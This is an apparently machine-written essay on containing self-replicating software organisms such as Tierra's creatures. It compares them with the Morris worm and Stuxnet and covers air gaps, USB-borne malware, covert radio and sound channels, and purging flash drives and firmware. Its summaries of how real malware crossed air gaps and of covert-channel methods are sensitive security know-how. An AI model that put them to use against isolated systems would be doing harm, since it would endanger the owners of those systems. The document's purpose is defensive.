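# Containing self-replicating software organisms: isolated computers, purged storage and virtual machines

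## What digital organisms are and what it takes for one to escape

A digital organism is a computer program that copies itself with occasional errors, so that a population of copies can evolve. Researchers in artificial life, the field that uses computers and chemistry to imitate or create living systems, breed these programs to run experiments on evolution. *Digital Evolution* (O'Neill, 2003) reports that the biologist Rich Lenski used them to re-examine an earlier study with bacteria. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy names their resemblance to computer viruses, which also copy themselves, as the primary moral concern about artificial life in software. Researchers can contain the organisms by disconnecting the laboratory computer from every network, purging its storage before reconnecting it, or writing the organisms in a language that works only inside a simulator.

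The encyclopedia entry *Introduction to Digital Evolution* lists what evolution by natural selection needs: offspring inherit their parents' traits, the traits vary, and the variation affects which organisms reproduce. A population of programs with those properties evolves. Pennock, who works with a later system named Avida, told Discover (2005) that it is "not a simulation of evolution; it is an instance of it." This matters for containment because the programs actually copy themselves in a machine's memory, which raises the question of what stops them from copying themselves beyond that machine.

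What a digital organism needs to escape depends on how computers run programs. A program in memory is a row of numbers that stand for elementary commands. The processor reads each number in turn and carries out its command. The commands a processor can carry out are its instruction set, and a program that a physical processor executes directly is native machine code. Different families of processor have different instruction sets, so code for one usually won't run on another. A programmer can also invent a virtual instruction set, which no physical processor has, and write an interpreter, a program that reads the invented instructions one at a time and carries them out. An organism's genome is its sequence of instructions, native or virtual. Everything beneath the organism that does not evolve (interpreter, operating system, firmware, hardware) is the host system.

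### Tierra

The best-known digital organisms belong to Tierra, which Thomas Ray, a biologist at the University of Delaware, first ran in January 1990. Ray (1991), in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, describes a block of memory, the "soup", that holds 60,000 instructions drawn from a virtual instruction set of 32. He put a single creature into it, the "ancestor", an 80-instruction program that only copied itself and was written to test the simulator.

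The ancestor searches for the marker patterns at its two ends, subtracts one address from the other to get its length, and requests a free block of that length from Tierra's simulated operating system. It copies itself into the block one instruction at a time and then divides, which gives the daughter its own simulated processor. The first replication takes 839 steps. After roughly 400,000 steps, the soup holds about 375 creatures and is 80 percent full, and a routine that Ray named the "reaper" starts deleting them. Creatures move up a queue as they age, and faster if their instructions fail, and the reaper deletes the one at the top.

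Tierra also introduces errors. The simulator flips a random bit in the soup about once per 10,000 instructions executed, and another about once per 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. For an 80-instruction genome, the second rate means a copying error in roughly one in every 12 to 31 daughters. Instructions also misfire occasionally, so a command to add one may add two, or nothing.

Ray did not plan most of what happened next. Creatures only 45 instructions long typically appeared within the first few million instructions executed, which took minutes on a laptop that ran 12 million an hour. Ray traced how a single flipped bit can produce one. The flip changes the marker for the ancestor's copying routine into the marker for the end of the creature. The mutant therefore computes its length as 45 and copies only that much, leaving out the copying routine. Its daughter cannot replicate alone,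 but Tierra protects a creature's memory only against writing, so any creature may execute another's code. The daughter lives as a parasite: when it calls for a copying routine, it runs the one in a neighbor's memory, if a neighbor lies within a few hundred instructions.

Hosts evolved resistance to the parasites, then parasites evolved ways around it, and then creatures evolved that captured the parasites' processors for their own replication. Ray's software saved over 29,000 different self-replicating genomes in several days of running. The parasites did not breach the simulator, because they used a permission that Tierra gave to every creature. But they show that a researcher who knows every instruction of the ancestor may not know what the soup contains an hour later, so inspecting the ancestor is a poor guarantee of safety.

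### Creatures, viruses and worms

*The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991) gives the usual definitions of the two older kinds of self-copying program. A worm runs independently and can send a fully working version of itself to other machines. A virus adds itself to other programs and runs only when its host program runs. Usage has varied. *With Microscope and Tweezers* (Eichin and Rochlis, 1989) used "virus" for a 1988 program that Spafford called a worm.

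Worms and viruses are defined by how they travel, whereas a digital organism is defined by heredity and need not travel at all. Tierra's creatures, for example, stay inside one block of memory. A creature that got out and spread would also be a worm, or a virus if it needed a host program, with the difference that its descendants might keep changing.

### The three links of an escape

A digital organism escapes when it, or a working descendant, replicates without permission on a machine outside the experiment. A copy must reach that machine, something there must execute it, and it must then replicate, so preventing any one of these steps prevents an escape.

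A copy can reach another machine over a network, on a disk that somebody carries, or by staying on the laboratory computer until somebody reconnects it. An air gap, the absence of any network connection, closes the network route for as long as it lasts. Purging, which means erasing storage so thoroughly that even laboratory techniques cannot recover the contents, removes copies that would otherwise still be on the machine when the gap ends. Neither barrier affects a copy that has already left the machine.

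The genome of a digital organism written in a virtual instruction set can be copied between computers like any other file, but it would not work as a program if a processor ran it as native code. Ray makes the strong claim that on a real computer such creatures are "nothing more than data" and no more dangerous than a word processor's text file.

The comparison with text files is a little less reassuring than it sounds, because whether a file is data or program depends on what reads it. Spafford (1994), in *Computer Viruses as Artificial Life*, agrees that pure data cannot spread a virus, because nothing executes it, but adds that some programs carry out commands they find in data files. An editor, for example, may obey special character sequences when it opens a text. The obvious reader for a Tierran genome is another copy of Tierra, and someone who installs Tierra and loads creatures into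 it has given permission for them to run.

None of the barriers directly targets the third link, although a virtual instruction set weakens it. To replicate, a program needs free memory, permission to write to it, and processor time. Tierra's creatures get all three through Tierra's own operating system, whereas a creature running as native machine code would have to get them from a real operating system.

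### Two early cases

Self-copying programs had got out of control well before Tierra. At Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, John Shoch and Jon Hupp wrote "worm" programs that spread across idle office computers to use their processing power. A running segment of a worm queried one machine after another until an idle one replied, then asked it to restart over the network and load its program from the segment (Shoch and Hupp, 1982, *The "Worm" Programs*). This worked only if the machine accepted the request, because nothing on the network could seize a busy computer. To reassure users, Shoch and Hupp gave the worms no code for writing to local disks.

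One night Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running on a few machines, and the next morning they found dozens of computers dead. When someone restarted one, the worm loaded itself again and the machine soon crashed. Some machines that might have held live segments of the worm were behind locked doors. The two had built in an emergency stop, a special packet to halt every segment, and it worked, but it left 100 dead machines around the building.

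Shoch and Hupp speculated that a copy had become corrupted in transit between machines, so that its start-up code no longer ran. If so, the cause was a copying error, which a biologist would call a mutation. The worm did damage without escaping in the strict sense, since the machines belonged to the pool it could use and the corrupted copies crashed instead of replicating. Corruption was only a guess, and the paper describes other ways for a worm to grow too large. If a network splits for a while, for example, each half of the worm treats the other as lost and replaces it. Better error checks, and a monitoring program that could shrink or kill an oversized worm, brought the problem under control. After the test period the worms ran flawlessly, one of them for more than a month.

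The Internet Worm, written by the Cornell student Robert T. Morris, spread without anyone's permission on November 2, 1988. It broke into computers through flaws in a mail program and a user-lookup service, and by guessing passwords. Spafford's retrospective fifteen years later, *A Failure to Learn from the Past*, cites estimates that the worm affected 3,000 to 6,000 machines, or 5 to 10 percent of the Internet.

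The Worm's progress depended heavily on the second link. It could run on only two families of computer, the Sun 3 and the VAX, and it carried a separately compiled version for each. One attack sent 536 bytes to a lookup service that had reserved space for 512. The overflow made a VAX execute instructions hidden in the message, but it only crashed the service on a Sun because the message contained no instructions for a Sun. Logs at the University of Pennsylvania recorded 210 attacks in twelve hours, all of which failed because no machine there was susceptible.

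Where the Worm did run, it made far too many copies of itself. Morris had included a check meant to stop copies from piling up on one machine, but one copy in seven skipped it, and in the others it often failed on heavily loaded computers. The load on one machine at the University of Utah, normally below 10 at night, climbed to 100.

About a day after the Worm's release, Spafford recounts, people at Purdue University found that they could keep it out by creating a directory named "sh" in one temporary folder, because the Worm tried to write its program under that name. By the morning of November 4, groups at MIT and Berkeley had turned the captured program back into readable source code. Both efforts worked because the copies behaved alike, so understanding one was enough to understand the outbreak.

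### What evolution would add

Levy (1992), in *Artificial life*, recounts that Ray at first meant to breed creatures in a real computer's memory, until Chris Langton and Doyne Farmer, two artificial-life researchers at Los Alamos, suggested a simulated computer. The most urgent reason Ray later gave for the change was that evolving machine code could turn into viruses or worms that would be hard to eradicate "due to their changing 'genotypes'". A scanner that looks for a known string of bytes finds only the creatures that still contain it. Levy adds that natural selection would favor the creatures that are hardest to remove, much as it favors insects immune to DDT. Deleting the creatures that a scanner recognized would leave the rest to multiply.

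Spafford compared computer viruses with a list of properties that researchers associate with life, and found that no virus known by 1994 evolved in the usual sense of the word. Many had variants, some only two or three instructions apart, but programmers appeared to have written those. Polymorphic viruses re-encrypt or rearrange their code with each infection, which defeats simple scanners, but their function stays the same. The nearest thing to an exception was a pair of Macintosh virus strains that could combine into something unlike either, though the resulting viruses usually could not reproduce. Spafford thought that someone might conceivably program a virus to evolve, but expected it to be many orders of magnitude larger than most of the programs it would infect, and so unlikely to spread far.

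The estimate of size looks wrong as a general claim about evolving programs. Tierra's ancestor has 80 five-bit instructions, or 50 bytes, while Spafford puts a typical virus at 200 to 4,000 bytes. But the ancestor can be so small because the simulator provides the mutations and a language that tolerates them. Real computers copy very accurately, so an escaped creature would have to bring its own source of errors or evolve much more slowly. It might be able to produce some variation itself. Ray found that once a soup had grown complex, sloppy copying by parasites shuffled the genomes even without added mutations.

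Ray's own paper contains a more serious objection. Native machine code is "brittle", meaning that almost any random change produces a program that does not work. Ray concedes that such code might not support significant evolution, which would make the danger of evolving viruses moot. The argument in 1991 was therefore that if native code could evolve, the result might be very hard to get rid of. Still, predictions that evolution will fail are a weak basis for safety. The Los Alamos researchers had warned Ray that mutations would break his programs too and that success would take years, but by Levy's account Tierra had parasites on its first night.

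Spafford concluded that viruses are not alive. Ackley (2000), in *Real artificial life*, doubted that anyone would want to say so of Melissa, a virus reported on more than 80,000 computers in under two weeks in 1999. The label hardly matters for containment. Melissa did not need to evolve, because plenty of machines would copy and run it. Spafford still considered experiments with viruses dangerous, likening them to work with smallpox or anthrax. He proposed, among other safeguards, building computing environments so unlike existing ones that a virus under study could not function anywhere else. Ray, who worried far more about evolution, had settled on the same safeguard.

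## Cutting the laboratory computer off from every network

Ray's first plan for containing his creatures, in late 1989, relied on hardware. According to Levy, he meant to run them on an isolated personal computer labeled "containment facility", with metal bars over its disk drive and serial port. Programs then entered and left a PC mainly on floppy disks or through the serial port, which could connect to a modem or, by cable, to another computer.

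Levy objects that negligence or sabotage could still carry the creatures to another computer, such as one of the University of Delaware's time-sharing mainframes. From there they could infect other users' jobs or spread to the international networks, neither of which would have defenses against them. But a mainframe could not ordinarily run machine code written for a PC, so the creatures were more likely to infect another PC, and the campus presumably had plenty.

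Ray followed advice to simulate a computer instead. In *Containment*, part of a later proposal, he applied the old label to the simulator, calling Tierra itself "a containment facility for digital organisms". But an isolated computer is still the obvious barrier for anyone who breeds organisms in native machine code, and a useful second barrier for anyone who doesn't fully trust a simulator.

### What an air gap has to remove

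According to Hindustan Times' *Insider threats, network air gaps, secret rooms*, information enters or leaves an air-gapped computer only when someone carries it by hand. Unplugging a cable is not enough to meet that standard.

A computer wired to a second computer that can reach the internet is only as isolated as the second one. Centrum.cz's *Čínští hackeři pronikli do sítě bez přístupu k internetu*, a Czech news report, describes an espionage case made public in June 2026. The intruders broke into a public web server and altered it to forward requests for certain addresses to an internal server. The internal server then opened a session on a machine inside the supposedly isolated network and ran a script there. An ordinary web request from outside could therefore run code on a network with no internet access. The oldest traces of the intruders date from 2016. The network was not strictly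 air-gapped, although its owners might well have said that it was.

Most laptops have Wi-Fi and Bluetooth built in. Switching them off in a menu only changes a setting, which other software can change back, so removing the radio card is safer.

Shared devices are easy to overlook. A printer that also serves the office network is a computer with its own memory, connected to both the laboratory computer and that network. A phone plugged into the laboratory computer to charge is a similar link to the outside, because USB cables carry data as well as power. Choi, Jung and Yoon (2026) note in *SPECTER* that USB ports remain available at isolated sites that permit charging.

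Removable drives have become harder to exclude since 1989, when Ray could block his disk drive and still use his keyboard. A current desktop computer typically uses the same kind of port for keyboards and storage drives, so blocking every port would make the machine nearly unusable. A laboratory can block the spare ports or set the operating system to refuse storage devices, but the second measure is again a software setting.

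People remain a risk even when a computer is cut off from every network. Hindustan Times reports that in November 2026 the chief of the Indian Air Force named insiders as a threat to military networks that outsiders cannot reach. In the rooms where American intelligence agencies keep their most sensitive work, people may keep a phone with them only with an official's approval, and in some areas they need permission in advance to copy files, even onto an approved disc. The agencies need such rules because their staff have legitimate reasons to carry files, and blocking all copying would also stop their work.

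### Why the gap keeps reopening

A computer that exchanged nothing with the outside would contain its creatures perfectly, but researchers need to take results out, and in digital evolution the most interesting results are the creatures themselves. Ray learned how the parasites worked by reading their genomes. Levy describes how Ray kept the genomes in a "gene bank", sorted them with a companion program called Beagle, and put some of them into fresh soups to see how they affected each other. If the genomes had been native machine code, the gene bank would have been a collection of working organisms that was easy to copy.

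A researcher could take out only population counts, or a printed listing of a genome, which nobody can run without typing it back in. Either would be much safer than a disk full of creatures, but the analysis would be slower, and a researcher with 29,000 genomes to compare before a deadline may copy them to a disk instead.

Software also has to be carried into the isolated computer. Urgent Communications' *USB devices the common denominator in all attacks on air-gapped systems* quotes Alexis Dorais-Joncas, of the security company ESET, who says that many attack programs built for isolated networks exploited flaws for which a patch already existed. He advises keeping air-gapped machines up to date, which means regularly carrying files to them. Patching matters less for a laboratory that is of no interest to spies, but the laboratory will still want to correct its own programs and start new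 experiments. A creature could escape on the drive that brings these files in, because the same drive usually comes back out.

Repairs also make it harder to keep a computer isolated. In the case that Centrum.cz describes, the intruders had replaced parts of the login system, and a mistake in removing the intruders' versions could have locked the administrators out of their own machines. The repair team had no internet connection for downloading clean replacements, so it built a replica of the whole network and tested each step there first. A small laboratory would be more likely to connect the computer to the internet briefly, or to send it to a repair shop with the disk still inside.

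The risk from these transfers accumulates. If each one independently has a chance *p* of carrying out a working creature, the chance of at least one escape in *n* transfers is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Suppose, for illustration, that *p* is one in a thousand. One transfer a week for ten years makes 520 transfers, with a total risk of about 40 percent. Halving the number of transfers would reduce it to about 23 percent. Experience in real laboratories provides no value for *p*, but even a small risk per transfer can make an air gap that looks safe on any given day unsafe over the life of a project.

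### How attackers have crossed real air gaps

The best evidence on how air gaps fail comes from espionage. ESET (2021) reviewed all 17 publicly known malware frameworks (sets of malicious programs that work together) for attacking air-gapped networks. Four of them had come to light in the first half of 2020. All 17 used USB drives to carry information across the gap and attacked computers running Windows.

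Most frameworks first infect a computer that has internet access, by ordinary means such as an email attachment. When someone plugs a USB drive into that computer, the framework puts malicious code on the drive, and the drive's owner carries it to the isolated machine. Less often, an accomplice on site prepares the drive and brings it in. About half of the frameworks could only send stolen data out. The others could also receive commands, which the attacker sent in on the same drives.

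Sometimes a flaw in Windows ran the malicious code on the isolated computer without any action by the user. In other cases the user opened a doctored document or installer, or an accomplice started the program deliberately. Over 75 percent of the frameworks used malicious shortcut files or "autorun" files, which tell Windows what to start when somebody inserts a drive. Microsoft patched more than ten critical flaws in its handling of shortcuts in the decade before the review.

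The count includes only frameworks that somebody caught. Security companies discover much new malware through reports that their products send back from customers' machines, and isolated machines send none. ESET calls this a significant blind spot. Several of the frameworks had been active for many years before anyone exposed them. Still, since all the known cases involved USB drives, many of the unknown ones probably did too.

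Even a simple program can take a long time to remove once it has crossed into an isolated network. In a talk at the Black Hat security conference, Guri (2018) recalled a worm that entered through a laptop attached to the network of the United States Central Command. It spread undetected to other networks, classified and unclassified, and the Pentagon spent nearly a year removing it.

#### Stuxnet

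The most famous program to reach isolated computers is Stuxnet, a worm that security researchers found in 2010. Falliere, O Murchu and Chien (2011), in *W32.Stuxnet Dossier*, say it was designed to reprogram industrial controllers, the small computers that run machinery in plants and pipelines, and to hide the change from the operators. Its target was the equipment that controlled the centrifuges in an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. The attackers could not reach the plant's computers over the internet, so they designed the worm to travel on USB drives. It exploited a flaw in how Windows handled shortcuts, which let it run from an infected drive without anyone launching it.

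Stuxnet recorded the time of each infection and some details of the infected computer, so its spread is unusually well documented. MCPmag's *Stuxnet Worm Targets Iran Facilites* (2011) gives the dossier's figures. The researchers traced 12,000 infections to five organizations in Iran, which the attackers had hit between June 2009 and May 2010. By the end of September 2010, the worm had infected more than 100,000 computers worldwide, over 60,000 of them in Iran.

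Stuxnet's wider spread did nothing for the attackers' aim. The worm was designed to delete itself from a USB drive once that drive had infected three computers, but this limit was weak because one computer could infect many drives. Stuxnet's developers presumably had much larger resources than those who wrote Shoch and Hupp's worm and the Internet Worm, yet all three worms outgrew their built-in limits.

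An earlier version of Stuxnet shows how work files can carry a program across a gap. According to Symantec's *Stuxnet 0.5*, it copied itself only by infecting the project archives of Step 7, the software engineers use to program the controllers. Whenever someone inserted a removable drive into an infected computer, the worm infected the archives on the drive. People then spread it by carrying the drive to another machine or emailing a project to a colleague. Because the worm travelled inside project files, a rule that allowed only those files to leave the room would not have stopped it.

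#### Later cases

Attackers have kept using the method because it works. TechRadar's *European government systems hit by air-gap malware attack* summarizes a later ESET investigation of GoldenJackal, a group that used USB drives and self-spreading malware to steal data from isolated government computers.

*APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks* (Park, 2026) analyzes a campaign that the security company Zscaler discovered in December 2025 and attributes to a North Korean group. One of the campaign's programs hides commands and stolen files on a removable drive, in a folder disguised as the Windows recycle bin. The data moves between the isolated computer and a networked one when someone carries the drive across.

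A second program in the campaign spreads the malware. When someone plugs in a drive with at least two gigabytes free, the program copies its components into a hidden folder, hides the owner's files and puts shortcuts with the same names in their place. On the next computer, the owner clicks on what looks like a document and starts the malware, which first checks whether that machine is already infected. This doesn't require a flaw in Windows because the user launches the malware. The file meant to hold the final malicious code starts out empty, so Park thinks the operators fill it in later, by hand or by a command.

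A digital organism selected for fast copying in memory has none of the abilities that let the spies' programs cross the air gap. People had designed those programs to recognize a drive, write files in the right format and get someone or something to start them. But a creature in native code could accidentally overwrite part of a program on the disk. If the researcher later took that program to another machine, the creature would travel with it, as viruses did before networks were common. A creature would not need to evolve any new ability if a student deliberately copied the gene bank onto a drive and ran a genome at home to see what happens.

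We can therefore learn a good deal from the espionage record about how often people carry drives across an air gap without knowing what is on them, but little about how often creatures would cross one unaided.

### Radio, sound and heat

Electronic equipment also gives off signals that travel without a cable. Hindustan Times recounts that in 1943 a researcher at Bell Labs noticed an oscilloscope across the room jump whenever a military cipher machine scrambled a letter. Bell's engineers then picked up signals from a working cipher center across a street, about 80 feet away, and within hours recovered about three-quarters of its messages.

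The cipher machines leaked signals by accident, but a program on an isolated computer can produce them on purpose through a covert physical channel. The program makes a component heat up, make sound or radiate in a pattern, and a nearby receiver turns the pattern back into bits. *Mind The Gap* (2024) lists radio channels that researchers have built from video cards, network cables and hard disk cables.

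The measured speeds vary greatly. In *TrojPix* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the program changes the colors of pixels too slightly for the eye to notice. This alters the voltages in the video cable, which acts as an antenna. The system reached 8.1 million bits per second and a range of 208 meters, but not both at once (The Hacker News, *New TrojPix Attack Leaks Data From Air-Gapped Systems via Video Cable Emissions*, 2026). In *SmartAttack* (2025), Guri sent data by ultrasound from a computer's speakers to a smartwatch. Choi and colleagues signaled by switching the power state of a USB device, which made a connected phone start and stop charging.

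The table's last column gives the time each channel would need to send the 400-bit genome of Tierra's ancestor, ignoring errors and extra bits for synchronization.

| Signal | Measured rate | Receiver | Time for 400 bits | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat from the processor | 1–8 bits per hour | Temperature sensor | 2–17 days | Choi and colleagues |
| USB power control | 0.2–1 bit per second | Phone or visual observer | 7–33 minutes | Choi and colleagues |
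| Magnetic field of the processor | Up to 5 bits per second | Phone's magnetic sensor | 80 seconds or more | Choi and colleagues |
| Ultrasound | Up to 50 bits per second | Smartwatch | 8 seconds or more | Guri |
| Radio from USB data lines | 160–640 bits per second | Software-controlled radio | 0.6–2.5 seconds | Choi and colleagues |
| Radio from a video cable | Up to 8.1 million bits per second | Radio receiver | 0.00005 seconds or more | Zhang and colleagues |

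A channel too slow to be a concern for large files can still leak digital organisms, because they are so small. Even a channel that uses heat would transmit the ancestor in under three weeks. A native-code organism would probably be larger. If it were the size of a typical virus, which Spafford puts at 200 to 4,000 bytes, a channel carrying one bit per second would still transmit it in about half an hour to nine hours.

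Errors are a more serious obstacle. When Guri sent 50 bits per second from a laptop's speakers, 12.5 percent of the bits arrived wrong at 6 meters. At that rate, a 400-bit genome would have arrived with about 50 errors, almost certainly enough to kill the organism. The error rate varied erratically with distance, and none of the bits were wrong at 7 meters but all of them were at 8. Sending more slowly could avoid the problem, since at 5 bits per second the laptop's signal had no errors at any distance up to 9 meters.

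The main protection is that no receiver is set up to pick up and decode the computer's signals. Guri's transmitter plays a tone of 18.5 kilohertz for a 0 and 19.5 kilohertz for a 1. The watch runs a program that filters out other sounds, waits for a prearranged opening pattern, identifies each tone and checks the message for errors. Without that program, the watch's microphone might pick up the tones, but the watch would not decode them. The attack therefore needs malware on both the computer and the watch. Zhang and colleagues' attack needs malware on the computer and someone outside with radio equipment. The USB channel needs malware with administrator's rights, plus either a phone running the attacker's software or somebody watching the charging indicator.

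Natural selection has no obvious way to build such a transmitter and receiver, because it favors a change only if the change leads to more copies. A mutant that happened to make the video cable broadcast its genome would leave no additional descendants, because no machine in range is decoding such broadcasts and running what they contain. Selection would therefore do nothing to preserve or improve the ability. The matching receiver could evolve only on another computer that the creatures had already reached.

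Evolution sometimes exploits physical effects that nobody planned for, as when an evolved circuit picked up radio signals from its surroundings. But extracting a program from a signal and running it is much harder than picking up the signal. Devices that act on signals without any planted software are a more plausible escape route. Guri mentions DolphinAttack, in which inaudible sounds give commands to voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa. These assistants accept spoken requests, not machine code, so a creature would have to produce, in sound, a request that led the phone to fetch and run a copy of it.

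A saboteur could build the receiver, but anyone able to do that could more easily carry a USB drive out of the laboratory. That may be why ESET found no confirmed use of a covert physical channel in any attack known by 2021. Removing the speakers and microphones, which Guri recommends for highly secure sites, costs almost nothing and is probably worth doing. The money needed to shield the room against radio would be better spent on controlling USB drives.

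### How long the protection lasts

An air gap blocks only the first step of an escape, in which a copy reaches another machine, and it relies on laboratory staff not to carry copies out by hand. This is a real weakness for organisms in native machine code, because many outside computers share the laboratory machine's instruction set and could run a copy that somebody carried out.

A stored genome can also outlast the isolation. Unlike a bacterial culture, which dies if nobody feeds it, a genome saved on a disk can work just as well ten years later. Ray's runs took days, but the computer that hosts such a run may stay in use long after the project ends, and whoever reuses it may never have heard of the experiment. If that person connects it to the office network before anyone has erased the disk, the organisms stored there will no longer be isolated.

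## Purging storage before a machine is reconnected

Operators have to remove the organisms before reconnecting a machine, and deleting the organisms' files is not enough. Deleting a file typically removes it from an index and marks its space as free, but its contents stay on the drive until something overwrites them. *In Search of Lost Data* (Schneider, Lautner and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2003 test in which two researchers bought 83 second-hand hard disks and found recoverable data on 49.

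Deletion works no better on flash memory, the chips in USB sticks and solid-state drives. In *Investigation of Data Deletion Vulnerabilities in NAND Flash Memory Based Storage* (2020), recovery software restored everything deleted with the ordinary Windows and Linux commands. Some solid-state drives also erase deleted data in the background, at times set by the drive, so it is hard to predict how much will remain. In *SSD Forensic* (2023), most of the files deleted from a SanDisk drive were recovered intact. In two of the four sets of test files, the drive had wiped nothing after 12 hours. Formatting the same drive left nothing to recover.

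### Clear, purge and destroy

The usual reference on erasing storage is NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, from the standards institute of the United States government. Its second revision appeared in September 2025 and replaced a version from 2014. In the public draft of that July, Chandramouli and Hibbard (2025) define three levels of erasure:

- **Clear** means replacing the data in every location that the user can address, normally by overwriting it. This defeats recovery software that works through the drive's ordinary commands.
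- **Purge** means making recovery infeasible even with state-of-the-art laboratory techniques, while leaving the device potentially reusable.
- **Destroy** means meeting the same standard as a purge and also leaving the device unable to store data.

On a magnetic disk, overwriting replaces the data everywhere except in damaged areas that the disk has taken out of use. Older instructions required up to 39 passes. Chandramouli and Hibbard advise against repeated overwriting, which they think adds very little protection, and recommend purging or destroying the disk instead. A purge uses the disk's built-in sanitize command or a degausser, a machine that wipes the disk with a strong magnetic field. The degausser has to match the disk, because some newer disks resist older degaussers. Degaussing leaves any current hard disk permanently unusable.

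Flash memory does not store data magnetically, so a degausser cannot erase it. Purging a flash drive requires a dedicated command that makes the drive erase its memory blocks, including those that ordinary commands cannot reach.

A self-encrypting drive uses a secret key to scramble everything it stores. Deleting the key, a technique called cryptographic erase, takes a fraction of a second and makes the data unreadable. This works only if the encryption was on before the organisms arrived and nobody has kept a copy of the key. Encryption software is less dependable for this purpose because it often keeps its keys in files on the same disk.

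The 2025 revision refers to other standards, chiefly IEEE 2883, for the detailed commands, so a laboratory also needs that document or the drive manufacturer's instructions.

Chandramouli and Hibbard wrote these guidelines to protect confidential data, so they fit digital organisms imperfectly. Under the draft, an unclassified drive that holds no personal or official-use information doesn't need to be erased. A gene bank holds neither, so a university could follow the guidelines and still pass self-copying programs on to the disk's next user. A purge must also prevent an expert from recovering the data, which is more than a laboratory usually needs, because people rarely try to revive leftover organisms.

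### What a flash drive keeps

Flash memory can write one page at a time, typically a few thousand bytes, but it can erase only a whole block of pages. A drive therefore changes a page by writing the new version somewhere else and updating an internal map, which leaves the old version where it was. To have room for this, drives contain more memory than users can address. Chandramouli and Hibbard give the example of a drive with 1,024 gigabytes of memory, of which the user sees 900.

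Wei, Grupp and colleagues (2011), in *Reliably Erasing Data From Flash-Based Solid State Drives*, measured how much data survives erasure. They filled drives with "fingerprints", recognizable 88-byte patterns with serial numbers and checksums, and tried to erase them. They then took the drives apart and read the memory chips directly, which bypassed the map. Their reading equipment cost $1,000 to build, and they estimated a simpler version would cost $200.

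The drives had 6 to 25 percent more memory than advertised. The team saved 1,000 small files on one drive and later found up to 16 old copies of some of them.

The built-in erase commands were unreliable. Of 12 drives, eight reported support for the standard command, but one of those encrypted its data, so the result could not be checked. Four of the other seven erased everything reliably. Two erased their data only if their firmware had recently restarted, and otherwise reported an error. The last reported success but left all its data intact, and a computer could still open its file system.

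Overwriting a whole drive twice usually erased it, but one drive still held about a gigabyte of old data after 20 passes. All 13 protocols tested for overwriting single files failed, leaving between 4 and 75 percent of the contents on solid-state drives and between 0.6 and 85 percent on USB drives. Degaussing seven flash chips left the data on all of them intact.

A small remainder matters more when purging a digital organism than it might for a database, because the organism needs only one intact copy. At one byte per instruction, Tierra's ancestor takes up 80 bytes, so a 4,096-byte flash page can hold 51 copies. A 1-terabyte drive with 7 percent spare capacity has about 70 gigabytes that the operating system can't reach, which is 17 million pages, or room for some 870 million ancestors. Ray's gene bank of 29,000 genomes would fit in 569 pages if each genome were that size. The gigabyte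 left on the drive that Wei and colleagues found hardest to erase could have held 12 million copies.

In 2011, the command that erases every block, including the spare ones, was still a draft, and none of the 12 drives supported it. It is now a normal way to purge a drive, and many drives also encrypt everything from the start. The 2011 failure rate of three drives in seven therefore probably overstates the risk with a good current drive. But the user still has to trust the manufacturer, as Chandramouli and Hibbard acknowledge, because the ordinary interface doesn't show the spare blocks.

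Cheap USB sticks can contain other people's data even when they are sold as new. Schneider, Lautner and colleagues bought promotional sticks, most of them for $2 to $4 each, and found such data on 75 of the 614 they analyzed. It included private photographs and files from smart televisions, so the manufacturers had evidently reused memory chips from discarded devices. *Poor Sanitization Practices and Questionable Digital Evidence* (Schneider, Fukami and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, found data on 76 of 1,211 cheap sticks and no sign of recycled chips in 435 expensive ones.

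Through the same trade, a laboratory's discarded chips could end up in a new USB stick that a stranger buys. The buyer would need recovery software to notice anything left on them, so the danger is slight, but destroying a $3 stick is easier than proving that it is clean.

### Malware that survives in firmware

Erasing every drive does not erase the firmware that starts the computer before the operating system loads. On current PCs this firmware, called UEFI, is stored in a chip on the motherboard. Reinstalling the operating system does not change it either, according to Kaspersky's *CosmicStrand*, which describes a malicious program that hides there.

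*Malware Buried Deep Down The SPI Flash* (Boutin and Vachon, 2018) describes LoJax, the first documented case of UEFI firmware malware on a victim's computer. The second, MosaicRegressor, writes a malicious file into the folder of programs that Windows starts automatically, and puts the file back if somebody removes it. Because the malware is stored in firmware, erasing the drive or even replacing it does not remove the infection (PC Gamer, *For only the second time, security researches found UEFI malware*).

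Kaspersky's *New BlackX UEFI bootkit exploiting Baton Drop* (2026) describes BlackX as a bootkit, malware that takes over the start-up process. Spies used it in early 2026 against diplomatic agencies in Central Asia, according to TecnoAndroid's *BlackX, il bootkit UEFI che aggira Secure Boot con Baton Drop*. Every victim had fully updated Windows, but withdrawing trust from the vulnerable start-up files required a separate manual step, which the administrators had not taken. Bootkits of this type usually keep their files on the drive, in a small partition that reinstalling Windows may leave untouched. Purging the whole drive would normally remove such a bootkit, but not LoJax.

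Attackers will probably keep finding firmware flaws to exploit. Binarly's *BrokenTrust* (2026) reports that 98 percent of the firmware released in 2025 contains at least one high-severity flaw. *Most data centers and servers on the planet could be vulnerable* (Fadilpašić, October 2026) describes a critical flaw in EDK II, shared code that many manufacturers use to build their firmware.

Unlike this malware, a creature has no designer. If one somehow wrote to the motherboard chip at random, it would be far more likely to stop the computer from starting than to install itself. The laboratory should still check the firmware if its creatures ran as native code with full control of the hardware, or if it suspects that ordinary malware has infected the machine.

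### Backups and neighboring machines

Tierra keeps its soup in working memory, which empties when the power goes off. But operating systems move parts of memory to the drive when memory runs short, and save nearly all of it when a laptop hibernates. So part of the soup can end up on the drive even if nobody saved it.

Scheduled backups copy the gene bank along with everything else. If someone purges the computer and then restores last month's backup, the organisms will return. A backup can also undo a cryptographic erase if it contains the key.

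Other computers on the same isolated network pose a similar problem. When somebody restarted one of the dead machines at Xerox, Shoch and Hupp's worm loaded itself again. Software organisms could return in the same way if a laboratory purges its computers one by one while the rest are running, so it has to shut down all the computers first.

Printers and network switches may have storage too. On some office equipment, the only way to erase it is a factory reset, which may delete the pointers to the data but leave the data itself. If the equipment could have received native code, destroying its storage is safer than relying on a reset.

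### What a remnant can do

A leftover genome does nothing until something executes it. If it lies in a drive's spare blocks, no program on the computer can read it unless the drive returns the old page by mistake. This is conceivable, because some drives rebuild their internal map at start-up from records stored beside the data, and a fault could bring back an outdated version of the map. But the page would most likely appear in the middle of an unrelated file, where nothing would run it.

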